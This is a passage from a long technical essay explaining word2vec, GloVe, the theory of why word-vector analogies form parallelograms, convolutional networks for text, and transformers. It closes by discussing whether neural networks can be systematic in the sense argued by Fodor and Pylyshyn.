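One way round this is to arrange the vocabulary as the leaves of a binary tree and predict the path to the right leaf. For a million words that takes about 20 two-way choices. Mikolov and colleagues used this method, the hierarchical softmax, at first. Later in 2013, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced a simpler one called negative sampling. It gives up on calculating the probability of each neighbour. For every real pair of words, the program draws $k$ random words from the vocabulary, and the model only has to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. For a centre word $w$, a real neighbour $c$ and random words $n_1, \dots, n_k$, training tries to maximise

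$$\log\sigma(u_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-u_{n_i}\cdot v_w),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the model can treat $\sigma(u_c \cdot v_w)$ as the probability that the pair is real. Working out the gradient shows what one step of size $\eta$ does to the centre word's vector:

$$v_w \leftarrow v_w+\eta\Big[\big(1-\sigma(u_c\cdot v_w)\big)\,u_c-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(u_{n_i}\cdot v_w)\,u_{n_i}\Big]$$

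The word's vector moves towards the real neighbour's vector and away from the random words' vectors, and it moves further when the prediction was worse. The vectors for "dog" and "puppy" keep moving towards those of the same neighbours, such as "barking" and "leash", so they tend to end up close together.

Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per pair worked well for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones. They drew these words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more likely to be drawn than they would be in proportion to frequency alone. A word 10,000 times rarer than another is drawn only 1,000 times less often. They had no theoretical reason for using 3/4, but it beat the alternatives on every task they tried.

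They also threw away most occurrences of very common words. "France" gains a lot from appearing near "Paris" but little from appearing near "the", which appears near almost everything. If a word makes up a fraction $f$ of the text, the program discards each occurrence with probability

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{t}{f}}$$

where $t$ is a threshold of about $10^{-5}$. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text and loses 98.6% of its occurrences, while a word that makes up one part in 100,000 loses none. With five random words per pair, subsampling cut the training time in one experiment from 38 minutes to 14 and slightly raised accuracy on a test of analogies, from 59% to 60%.

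### Why the model is shallow

Earlier neural language models had non-linear hidden layers. A typical feedforward model joined the vectors of the previous 10 words end to end and fed them through a hidden layer to predict the next word. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the hidden layer accounted for most of the computation. If the vectors have 100 numbers each, the hidden layer has 500 units and the vocabulary has a million words, then by their formulas one training example needs about 511,000 operations, of which 500,000 connect the word vectors to the hidden layer. CBOW with the same 10 words needs about 3,000. They acknowledged that the non-linear layer "is what makes neural networks so attractive", but removed it, hoping that a simpler model trained on far more text would learn better vectors. One computer could then process more than 100 billion words in a day.

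Word2vec consists of two tables of vectors and a dot product. For the 692,000 words that occurred at least five times in a billion words of news, at 300 dimensions, the tables hold 2 × 692,000 × 300 = 415 million numbers, about seven times as many as the network that won ImageNet in 2012. They take up 1.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number. But each training step with five negative samples uses only seven vectors, one for the centre word, one for its neighbour and five for the random words. These contain 2,100 numbers, about one in 200,000 of the total.

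The model is large but has no depth. Its only non-linear function is the $\sigma$ at the output, so its two tables, like any two linear layers, can be multiplied into one, with 692,000 rows and 692,000 columns. Because the model has only 300 dimensions to represent that table, it can't store each pair of words separately and has to generalise.

### What the dot products converge to

The target values of word2vec's training can be worked out without running it. Levy and Goldberg did this for skip-gram with negative sampling in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014).

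Let $N$ be the number of word pairs that the program collects from the text. Word $w$ is the centre word in $n_w$ of them, word $c$ is the neighbour in $n_c$, and the two occur together in $n_{wc}$. The program draws $k$ random words for each of the $n_w$ pairs, and each draw gives $c$ with probability $n_c/N$. (Levy and Goldberg ignore the power of 3/4 here.) So $c$ turns up as a random partner for $w$ about $k\,n_w n_c/N$ times. Writing $x$ for the dot product $u_c \cdot v_w$, the part of the objective that depends on $x$ is

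$$\ell(x)=n_{wc}\log\sigma(x)+\frac{k\,n_w n_c}{N}\log\sigma(-x)$$

At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

$$n_{wc}\,\sigma(-x)-\frac{k\,n_w n_c}{N}\,\sigma(x)=0$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, this rearranges to

$$x=\log\frac{n_{wc}\,N}{n_w n_c}-\log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. Linguists had used it to measure word association for decades before word2vec.

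Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, $w$ occurs in 100 of them, $c$ in 200, and they occur together in 20. By chance they would occur together 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 times, so they do so 10 times as often as expected, and their PMI is log 10, about 2.30. With $k = 5$, the best dot product is log 10 − log 5 = 0.69. Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, reach the same result by counting examples. This pair appears in training 20 times as a real pair and about 5 × 2 = 10 times as a random one, so the best probability the model can give that it is real is 20/30, or 2/3, which equals $\sigma(0.69)$.

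The objective therefore depends on the text only through the counts of word pairs. Two collections of text with the same counts would have the same ideal vectors, even if their sentences were very different. If these vectors fail at a task that requires more than pair counts, the failure is evidence of the limits of pair counts, not of neural networks in general.

The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. In practice they never do. A vocabulary of 692,000 words has about 479 billion possible pairs, and word2vec has 415 million numbers to fit them with. For two words that never occur together, the best value is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reach. Training therefore only approximates the best values, and it fits frequent pairs more closely because they contribute more to the objective.

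The compromise seems to help with analogies about grammar. Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec, trained on Wikipedia with 1,000 dimensions, with a method that needs no training. It represents each word by its full row of PMI values, shifted by log $k$ and with negative values set to zero. These rows came within 0.0001% of the best possible value of word2vec's objective, while word2vec's vectors missed it by 6 to 7%. The two methods did about equally well on tests of word similarity. But on grammar analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec got up to 62.7% right and the PMI rows at most 46.6%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec's extra weight on frequent pairs helped, because these questions depend on common words such as "the" and "had".

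### The analogy results

Word2vec became famous for solving analogies, although its training objective doesn't include them. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 19,544 such questions. The 8,869 semantic ones cover five relationships, including capital cities, currencies and family members. The 10,675 syntactic ones cover nine, including plurals, past tenses and comparatives. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" does to "big", the program calculates

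$$v_{\text{biggest}}-v_{\text{big}}+v_{\text{small}}$$

and looks for the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. It skips the three words in the question, a rule that turned out to matter a good deal. Only the exact expected word counts as correct, so a synonym is a mistake.

In the main comparison, four models learned vectors of 640 numbers from the same 320 million words.

| Model | Semantic questions | Syntactic questions |
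|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural language model | 9% | 36% |
| Feedforward neural language model | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The models without a hidden layer did best, but this is weak evidence against depth. The feedforward model had only one hidden layer, and the test used only the word vectors from each network, ignoring the layers above them, where a network would combine words into something larger. On a task that involves whole sentences, Mikolov and colleagues found that recurrent networks did better than skip-gram. Given 1,040 sentences with a missing word and five options for each, skip-gram chose correctly 48% of the time and recurrent networks 55.4%. A combination of the two reached 58.9%, then the best result on that test.

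Training on more data worked. On six billion words of news, a feedforward model with vectors of 100 numbers took 14 days on 180 processor cores and answered 50.8% of the analogy questions correctly. Skip-gram could use vectors ten times as long, and it took two and a half days on 125 cores and answered 65.6% correctly.

Adding vectors can also combine meanings to some extent. The sum of "Russian" and "river" is close to "Volga River", and the sum of "Vietnam" and "capital" is closest to "Hanoi". Mikolov and colleagues explain this through the softmax, in which a vector's dot products work like logarithms of probabilities. Adding two vectors therefore multiplies the probabilities, so the words that score well are those likely to appear near both "Vietnam" and "capital". They thought this pointed to "a non-obvious degree of language understanding", which overstates what is gained by finding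 words associated with both inputs. Addition fails on phrases such as "Air Canada", whose meaning is not the sum of "air" and "Canada". To handle these, they found word pairs that occur together unusually often and gave each pair its own vector, as if it were a single word. This works for names, but the model memorises the phrase instead of building its meaning from the parts.

### GloVe

Word2vec passes over the text one window at a time and never writes down the counts it depends on. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, count first and fit the vectors to the counts afterwards. They start from ratios. In their six billion words of text, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither, the ratio was close to 1. To turn such ratios into differences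 between vectors, GloVe makes dot products match the logarithms of counts. If $X_{ij}$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are adjustable constants, training minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(v_i\cdot u_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

The weight $f$ is $(X_{ij}/100)^{3/4}$ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so pairs that never occur have no effect. This differs from word2vec, where random sampling pushes unrelated words apart. The results are still similar. With 300-dimensional vectors trained on six billion words, GloVe scored 71.7% on the analogy test and skip-gram scored 69.1%.

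Both methods produce static embeddings, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence, so "bank" has one vector for both a river bank and a savings bank. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) report in *A New Pair of GloVes* that people still use static embeddings where computing power or data is scarce and in interpretability research. They retrained GloVe because the 2014 vocabulary had no entry for words such as "covid". The new vectors, trained on about twice as much text from Wikipedia and news, scored 71.8%, about the same as in 2014. They were better at recognising names in recent news, so the new text helped with new words but did not improve the geometry of the vectors.

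### Why analogies form parallelograms

If king − man + woman equals queen, the four word vectors form a parallelogram, with the line from "man" to "king" parallel to the line from "woman" to "queen". For years nobody had a good explanation of why training produces this shape. The 2018 paper on linear analogies proved that such analogies hold under certain conditions, but one condition is that the vectors reproduce the table of word associations exactly, which real vectors don't.

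Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it without that condition. They describe each word by a list of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and masculine or feminine. Their main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's company independently of the others. If $a_{ir}$ is attribute $r$ of word $i$, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence is then a product with one factor for each attribute:

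$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\prod_{r=1}^{d}F_r(a_{ir},a_{jr})$$

Suppose a word occurs near "prince" at the chance rate multiplied by 1.8 if it is royal or 0.2 if it is not, and again by 1.5 if it is masculine or 0.5 if it is feminine. The ratios to chance are then 2.7 for "king", 0.9 for "queen", 0.3 for "man" and 0.1 for "woman". "King" occurs near "prince" three times as often as "queen" does, relative to chance, and "man" three times as often as "woman", so both differences in logarithms equal log 3. Another neighbour would give a number other than 3, but the same one for both pairs. The rows of the PMI table therefore satisfy king − queen = man − woman exactly. The raw ratios do not satisfy this equation, since 2.7 − 0.9 is 1.8 and 0.3 − 0.1 is 0.2. Using counts from Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from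 the raw ratios.

The assumption implies almost directly that the parallelogram holds in the full table. More informatively, the logarithmic table in this model has at most $d + 1$ independent directions, however many words there are, so vectors with about as many dimensions as there are attributes can hold all of its structure. The compression that invalidated Levy and Goldberg's derivation is therefore, in effect, harmless here.

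The theory also explains the odd finding that analogies survive when researchers delete every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a co-occurrence table of 65,536 entries. Deleting all the pairs that differ only in gender changes just 256 of those entries. The information about gender in the vectors comes from the rest of the vocabulary, including words such as "prince" and "she". When Korchinski and colleagues made similar deletions in the Wikipedia counts, accuracy barely dropped. They acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot, including words with several senses and attributes that apply only within a category.

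A second line of theory deals with training. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve with pen and paper. In place of PMI, the target for each pair of words becomes

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

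where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the words occur together and $P_iP_j$ is the probability expected by chance. For the pair in the worked example, $M$ is 0.0018/0.0011, or about 1.64, against a PMI of 2.30. The important difference is for pairs that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity and $M$ is only −2, so these pairs cannot dominate the fit.

Starting from small random vectors, the model learns the table one pattern at a time. Each pattern, or eigenvector, is a set of scores across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how much of the table it accounts for. If a pattern's initial strength is $s^2$, the model picks it up after a time of roughly

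$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

A pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes about half as long to learn. When the model was trained on Wikipedia, the first pattern picked out names of people, the second words about government and the third words about geography. Learning stops when all the dimensions are used, so a 200-dimensional model learns the 200 strongest patterns. The difference between words such as "went" and "going" depends mostly on a few of the strong patterns, and many of the weaker patterns only add noise.

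Karkada and colleagues tested the approximation with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. Word2vec solved 68.0% of the analogies, their trained approximation solved 65.1%, and a direct calculation of the strongest patterns in $M$, without training, solved 66.3%. The same calculation on the PMI table solved 8.4%. PMI is therefore a poor approximation of what word2vec learns with 200 dimensions, even though it is what word2vec would learn with unlimited dimensions. The theory assumes that a word's two vectors are identical, which is not true of word2vec as people use it, but the close scores suggest that this matters little.

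The same approach also explains why word vectors arrange the months in a circle. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that the strongest patterns in a table of such counts are sine and cosine waves, which place the twelve months around a circle at intervals of 30 degrees. They found this circle in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. So some of the structure inside deep models is already present in pair counts, and a model can learn it without deep layers. Similarly, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, show that training a model to predict the next word in effect factorises a table of which words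 follow which contexts. However, their proof treats each context's vector as freely adjustable, whereas a language model has to compute it from the words in the context, using deep layers that word2vec lacks.

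## What separates the two designs, and what transformers changed

A convolutional network and word2vec both turn an input into a list of numbers and learn by gradient descent, but they have little else in common.

| | Convolutional network for images | Word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Measured brightness of each pixel | A word's place in a vocabulary list |
| Training signal | Usually labels that people gave to photographs | Neighbouring words in ordinary text |
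| Depth | 8 layers in 2012, up to 152 in 2015 | Two tables of vectors, no hidden non-linear layer |
| Non-linearity | After almost every layer | Only at the output |
| Position | Each filter weight belongs to one place in the patch | Word order inside the window has no effect |
| New input | Computes a vector for any image | Has no vector for a word outside its vocabulary |

Of the differences between the two designs, only the difference in input comes from the nature of images and words. Engineers chose the rest. For example, Fukushima trained the Neocognitron without labels, and engineers can stack many layers on top of word vectors.

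The difference in input affects how engineers can create extra training examples. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if it shifts by a few pixels, so they can shift and mirror their photographs. In text, changing one letter turns "now" into "not". Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, ruled out such distortions because the exact order of characters can carry the meaning. Paying people to reword millions of texts would have cost too much, so they swapped some words for synonyms from a thesaurus.

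New sentences are a bigger problem for word2vec than new words. Johnson and Zhang (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, counted 1.3 million different words in 3.6 million Amazon reviews. Only 221,000 of them occurred at least five times, so a word2vec model with that minimum would have no vector for more than a million words. But those words make up little of the text, since the 30,000 most common words cover about 98% of it. Most long sentences, by contrast, are new. Word2vec produces vectors only for words, and the simplest way to represent a sentence is to average the vectors of its words.

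### Two sentences with the same words

Marcus's pair of sentences, "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary", shows what averaging loses. Both contain the same five words, so both have the same average:

$$\tfrac15\left(v_{\text{John}}+v_{\text{promised}}+v_{\text{Mary}}+v_{\text{to}}+v_{\text{leave}}\right)$$

No classifier working from this average can tell them apart, however good the word vectors are.

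A convolution can distinguish two sentences that contain the same words in a different order. For example, a filter two words wide could add 1 if the first word is "leave", add 1 if the second word is "Mary", and then subtract 1. With a blank at each end of the sentence, the filter has six positions. For "John promised Mary to leave" it gives −1, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0. For "John promised to leave Mary" it gives −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1. The rectified linear unit then replaces the negative values with 0, which leaves only the 1 in the second sentence.

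Without the rectifier, both rows add up to −4. Every word passes through each slot of the filter exactly once, so the sum depends only on which words are present. Like word2vec's average, the output of a purely linear convolution followed by averaging does not depend on word order. A non-linear step is needed for word order to change the result.

In "John promised Mary to leave", John is to leave, but in "John persuaded Mary to leave", Mary is. Working out who leaves is harder than telling the sentences apart, because it requires combining the verb with "Mary to leave", which is the same in both. A filter three words wide cannot cover all four words, but two layers of such filters cover five.

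Each further layer adds two words, and Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, note that four layers cover nine. In "John promised Mary, who had been waiting since noon, to leave", the stretch from "promised" to "leave" is ten words long, one more than four layers can cover. A fifth layer would cover it, but a longer interruption would exceed that network's span too. Text networks often finish by taking each filter's highest value anywhere in the text. This step can combine distant words, but it records only that "promised Mary" and "to leave" both occurred, not whether they belong together.

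### Convolutional networks on text

Researchers began seriously applying convolution to text around 2014. Johnson and Zhang (2015), in *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks*, treated a document as an image one pixel high. Each word was a pixel with 30,000 channels, one per vocabulary word, all set to 0 except its own. They compared filters that kept the order of the words in each window with filters that ignored it. Filters that kept the order made fewer errors in judging whether reviews were positive, both for films (8.4% against 8.7%) and for electronics (7.6% against 8.4%). Filters that ignored the order made fewer errors in sorting news into 55 topics (9.3% against 10.0%).

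The filters could also handle some new phrases. The network responded correctly to "am entirely satisfied", which was not in its training data, because it had learned that "am" and "satisfied" with a harmless word between them indicate a happy customer. This is a modest kind of systematic generalisation, limited to three-word phrases.

Zhang and LeCun (2015) went further in *Text Understanding from Scratch*, giving a nine-layer network raw characters instead of words, up to 1,014 per text. It sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, such as company, village and film, with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for a method that counted the 5,000 most common words. Zhang and LeCun took this as evidence that a machine can understand text without any built-in knowledge of words or grammar.

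Their follow-up weakens the claim. With Junbo Zhao, they tested more methods on eight datasets, and counting sequences of up to five words was 98.6% accurate on the encyclopedia entries, better than any character network. Doing well on a task that counting can solve is weak evidence of understanding. The character networks did beat counting on the largest datasets. Trained on three million Amazon reviews, the best of them gave the wrong star rating 40.4% of the time, against 44.7% for the best counting method. Zhang and colleagues concluded that language could be treated as "a signal no different from any other kind".

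If so, depth should help with text as it had with images, and it did, up to a point, for networks that read text as characters. Conneau and colleagues (LeCun among them) predicted star ratings for Yelp reviews with networks of increasing depth. The error fell from 37.6% with 9 convolutional layers to 35.3% with 29, then rose to 37.4% with 49. The 49-layer network also did worse on its training data, as plain image networks do when they get too deep. Adding residual connections lowered the 49-layer network's error to 36.2%.

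But a network with one layer of filters over words did better than the 29-layer character network. Johnson and Zhang reported an error of 34.2% on the same Yelp task and lower errors on seven of the eight datasets. Their network also ran more than a hundred times faster, though it had about ten times as many parameters. They warn that the comparison isn't rigorous because Conneau and colleagues, unlike them, cut every text to about 1,000 characters.

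Le, Cerisara and Denis (2018) tested depth with both kinds of input in *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best of four deep versions in each case.

| Task | Characters, shallow | Characters, deep | Words, shallow | Words, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 90.7 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Yelp, positive or negative | 94.4 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
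| Yelp, star rating | 60.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| Encyclopedia classes | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Yahoo question topics | 70.2 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.4 |

Depth helped with characters on every task, although most of the gains were small. With words it never helped. (The deep word networks had a handicap on the Yahoo questions, where a shortage of memory limited them to 40% of the training examples.)

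Depth probably helps character networks more than word networks because words are already meaningful units. A single letter means almost nothing, so a character network must use its early layers to assemble letters into words, much as an image network assembles edges into eyes. A word network starts with a vocabulary list of those units, and nobody has such a list for images. Le and colleagues suspect instead that depth suits images because pixel values are dense and continuous, whereas text is discrete and sparse, but depth also helped their character networks, whose input is as discrete as words. Their word networks had a further advantage over the character networks because they started from word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news.

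Depth can help with words too if there is enough data. Johnson and Zhang (2017), in *Deep Pyramid Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization*, built a 15-layer network that halves the length of the text after every two or so layers, so the span it can take in roughly doubles each time. Compared with their shallow network, it reduced the error on Yelp star ratings from 32.4% to 30.6% and improved on all five larger datasets, but made little difference on the three smaller ones. All these tasks sort texts into a few classes, and a phrase like "very disappointing" is often enough to choose the class, so they are a weak test of whether a deep network can work out who promised what to whom.

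### Attention

Translation is a harder test, because one word can depend on another far away. The usual tool was a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a vector forward. In a 50-word sentence, information from the first word has to pass through 49 steps to reach the last. A stack of convolutions three words wide needs 25 layers to connect them. The longer the path between two words, the harder it is to learn how they relate.

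Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which relates any two words in a single step through attention. Each word starts with a vector $x_i$. The layer multiplies it by three learned tables of weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one word is compared with the keys of all the words, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The word's new vector is the weighted average of the values:

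$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which would push the softmax towards giving all the weight to one word and make the gradients tiny, so the formula divides by $\sqrt d$. For a whole sentence at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the same calculation is

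$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In a convolution, the weight on a neighbouring word depends only on its distance, and that weight stays fixed after training. Attention computes the weight from the two words themselves, so it changes from sentence to sentence.

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a Google post announcing the design, uses the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". If the last word were "road", the bank would more likely be a building. Suppose values have just two numbers, one for buildings and one for water, and that "bank" has the value (1, 1), "river" (0, 2) and "road" (2, 0). To keep the sums short, ignore the other words. If the query of "bank" scores 0 against its own key and 1.1 against the key of "river", the softmax gives weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. The new vector for "bank" is

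$$0.25\,(1,1)+0.75\,(0,2)=(0.25,\ 1.75)$$

Replacing "river" with "road" and keeping the same scores gives (1.75, 0.25). The numbers are invented, but Uszkoreit reports that Google's English–French model gave "river" a high weight when it processed "bank".

A real transformer does this several times in parallel, with different learned tables. Vaswani and colleagues used eight of these attention heads in each layer, so that one could link verbs to their subjects while another linked pronouns to nouns. After attention, each word's vector passes through a small network with a rectified hidden layer of 2,048 units. This network uses the same weights for every word, which makes it a convolution one word wide. Residual connections run around both the attention step and the network. The transformer kept weight sharing and residual connections from image recognition but dropped the fixed window.

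It also dropped word order. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so if every word can attend to every other, Marcus's two sentences would again give the same five output vectors, however many layers the network had. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a vector for the position to each word's vector before the first layer. Its entries are sines and cosines:

$$PE_{pos,\,2i}=\sin\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right),\qquad PE_{pos,\,2i+1}=\cos\!\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

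"Mary" in third place then has a different input vector from "Mary" in fifth place. Moving a fixed number of words along the sentence rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, which should make relations such as "the word before this one" easy to learn. Learned position vectors worked about equally well.

Attention compares every word with every other, so a text of 1,000 words requires a million comparisons per head in each layer. At the sentence lengths common in translation, the transformer still took less computation to train than its rivals. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the best single convolutional network in the comparison scored 25.2.

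Two further results bear on Marcus's complaints about grammar. Uszkoreit describes two sentences, one in which "it" refers to an animal and one in which "it" refers to a street. French needs a different pronoun for each, and the transformer got both right, while Google Translate at the time did not. One attention head had put most of its weight on the correct noun each time. The second result is stronger evidence than this single example, which Google chose. With little modification, the same design learned to divide sentences into nested phrases, and it outperformed all but one of the earlier systems, many of which were built specially for the task. A network that reads a flat sequence can evidently learn a good deal about clauses inside clauses.

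### From static to contextual embeddings

A contextual embedding is a vector that a network computes for a word in a particular sentence, so "bank" gets a new vector in each sentence. ELMo, released by the Allen Institute for AI in early 2018, made such embeddings popular before transformers became the usual way to compute them. It combined the internal vectors of two recurrent networks, one that predicted each next word from left to right and another that worked from right to left. A small convolutional network built ELMo's input vectors from characters, so ELMo could produce vectors even for words that were not in its training data.

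BERT, a transformer of 12 or 24 layers, followed later that year. Google trained it mainly by hiding about 15% of the words in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. Word2vec's CBOW task is similar, but CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words, while BERT passes them through its layers along with their positions. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, compared with 100 billion for Google's published word2vec vectors, so any advantage it has over them does not come from more training text.

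OpenAI's GPT models, which began in 2018, use a transformer that attends only to earlier words and predicts the next one. A model trained this way can write text by adding one predicted word after another. Current language models extend this approach with far more parameters and text, and are then trained further on instructions and feedback.

Transformers also mostly solved the problem of unknown words. Vaswani and colleagues split their English and German text using a vocabulary of about 37,000 word pieces, so a rare word becomes a sequence of familiar parts. "Unbanklike" might become "un", "bank" and "like", which the layers then combine. A modern language model keeps word2vec's symbolic input and its training on unlabelled text, but it resembles the image network in its depth, non-linearity, use of position and ability to handle new inputs.

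### How much of the contrast came from depth

The Stanford linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning noticed the problem with the early comparisons in 2015. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (Manning, 2015), he wrote that deep learning had cut errors in vision and speech by 25% or 50%, but had brought more modest gains in higher-level language tasks. Most of those gains came from word vectors, and using word2vec or GloVe, he wrote, "is not actually building Deep Learning models". He thought the dramatic improvements might be possible only for signals such as images and sound, but he expected deep models to be useful for language as well.

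Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how misleading the comparison could be. In one method, they grouped word2vec vectors into 5,000 clusters, counted how many words of a text fell into each, and fed the counts to a linear classifier. This method came last on all eight datasets, with an error of 9.6% on the encyclopedia entries. A nine-layer convolutional network using word2vec vectors had an error of 1.4% on the same entries. Anyone who judged neural methods for language by the 9.6% figure would have blamed language for a fault in the model. Not all of the difference is due to depth, since clustering throws away information, and simply counting words gave an error of 3.4%.

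Image recognition has moved towards the design that language models use. *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) already lists an image generator alongside BERT among the transformer's early uses. The vision transformer, which Google introduced in 2020, turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a vector, adds a vector for its position, and processes the patches as BERT processes words. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs alone, it did somewhat worse than residual networks of similar size, but with up to 300 million photographs it matched or beat them. A transformer can therefore learn much of what convolution builds in, but it needs many more photographs to do so.

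One network can now handle both images and text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "large language model" for any large transformer that processes language, computer code, images or similar material. If such a model is more reliable with photographs than with sentences, or the other way round, a difference between convolution and word2vec cannot be the reason.

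Depth does not explain all of Marcus's objections. The GPT-2 that counted seventeen frogs on a log was a deep transformer, and in his 2018 paper he criticised deep recurrent networks as well as word2vec. The difference in tasks between the early comparisons may matter more. Researchers usually tested vision by having networks sort photographs into fixed classes, while critics tested language by asking for inferences. When networks sorted text into fixed classes too, as with the encyclopedia entries, they got more than 98% right. A fair comparison would need vision tasks, such as working out who in a photograph is about to leave, that are as open-ended as questions about a text.

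## Theoretical arguments about learning meaning from text

Replacing word2vec with a transformer answers the objections to shallow models, but some critics of deep learning make arguments that would apply to a network of any depth. A few of these arguments apply to anything that learns only from text. A better test score does not refute such an argument, so each must be judged on its premises.

### Systematicity

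In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the 1988 paper behind much of Marcus's case, Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that language and thought share a property they call systematicity. A native speaker who can say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" can also say "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", while a tourist who learned the first sentence from a phrase book may not know how to say the second. Similarly, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

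Symbols explain this easily. If a mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, then the parts and the rule for combining them are enough to form either thought. A neural network need not contain such parts. An engineer could wire one to represent the first thought but not the second, so being a network would not explain why no human mind has that gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind manipulates symbols. They allow that a network of neurons may carry out the manipulation, much as transistors carry out a computer program.

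Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a reply by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who argued that a program can use the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" without being systematic, for instance if a programmer allows "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept that such programs are possible but point out that forbidding the second sentence takes an extra rule. A symbolic system is systematic by default, while a network has to become systematic through its design or training.

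Goodale and Mascarenhas also insist that the 1988 argument was about explaining human minds. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Trust in a network depends on how it behaves, so even if their argument is sound, it shows only that the network's architecture does not guarantee systematic behaviour. Whether training can produce that behaviour anyway is a separate question.

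Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a neural network could learn to combine words systematically. They trained a small transformer on many invented languages in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as "repeat the previous disc three times". The network received a few examples and then had to apply the operations to a word it had seen only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic, using 100 random queries with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none. On one query it was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. The training languages had repeated discs between two and eight times, and the network could not learn to repeat a disc nine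 times, or once.

These failures show the limits of one small, narrowly trained network. (Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new queries, although they expect that people would do better.) Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that large language models are much less patchy, and that people are less systematic than the 1988 argument assumes. But they acknowledge that capital letters or misspellings can still change how a model responds to a dangerous request.

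### Extending a rule to new words

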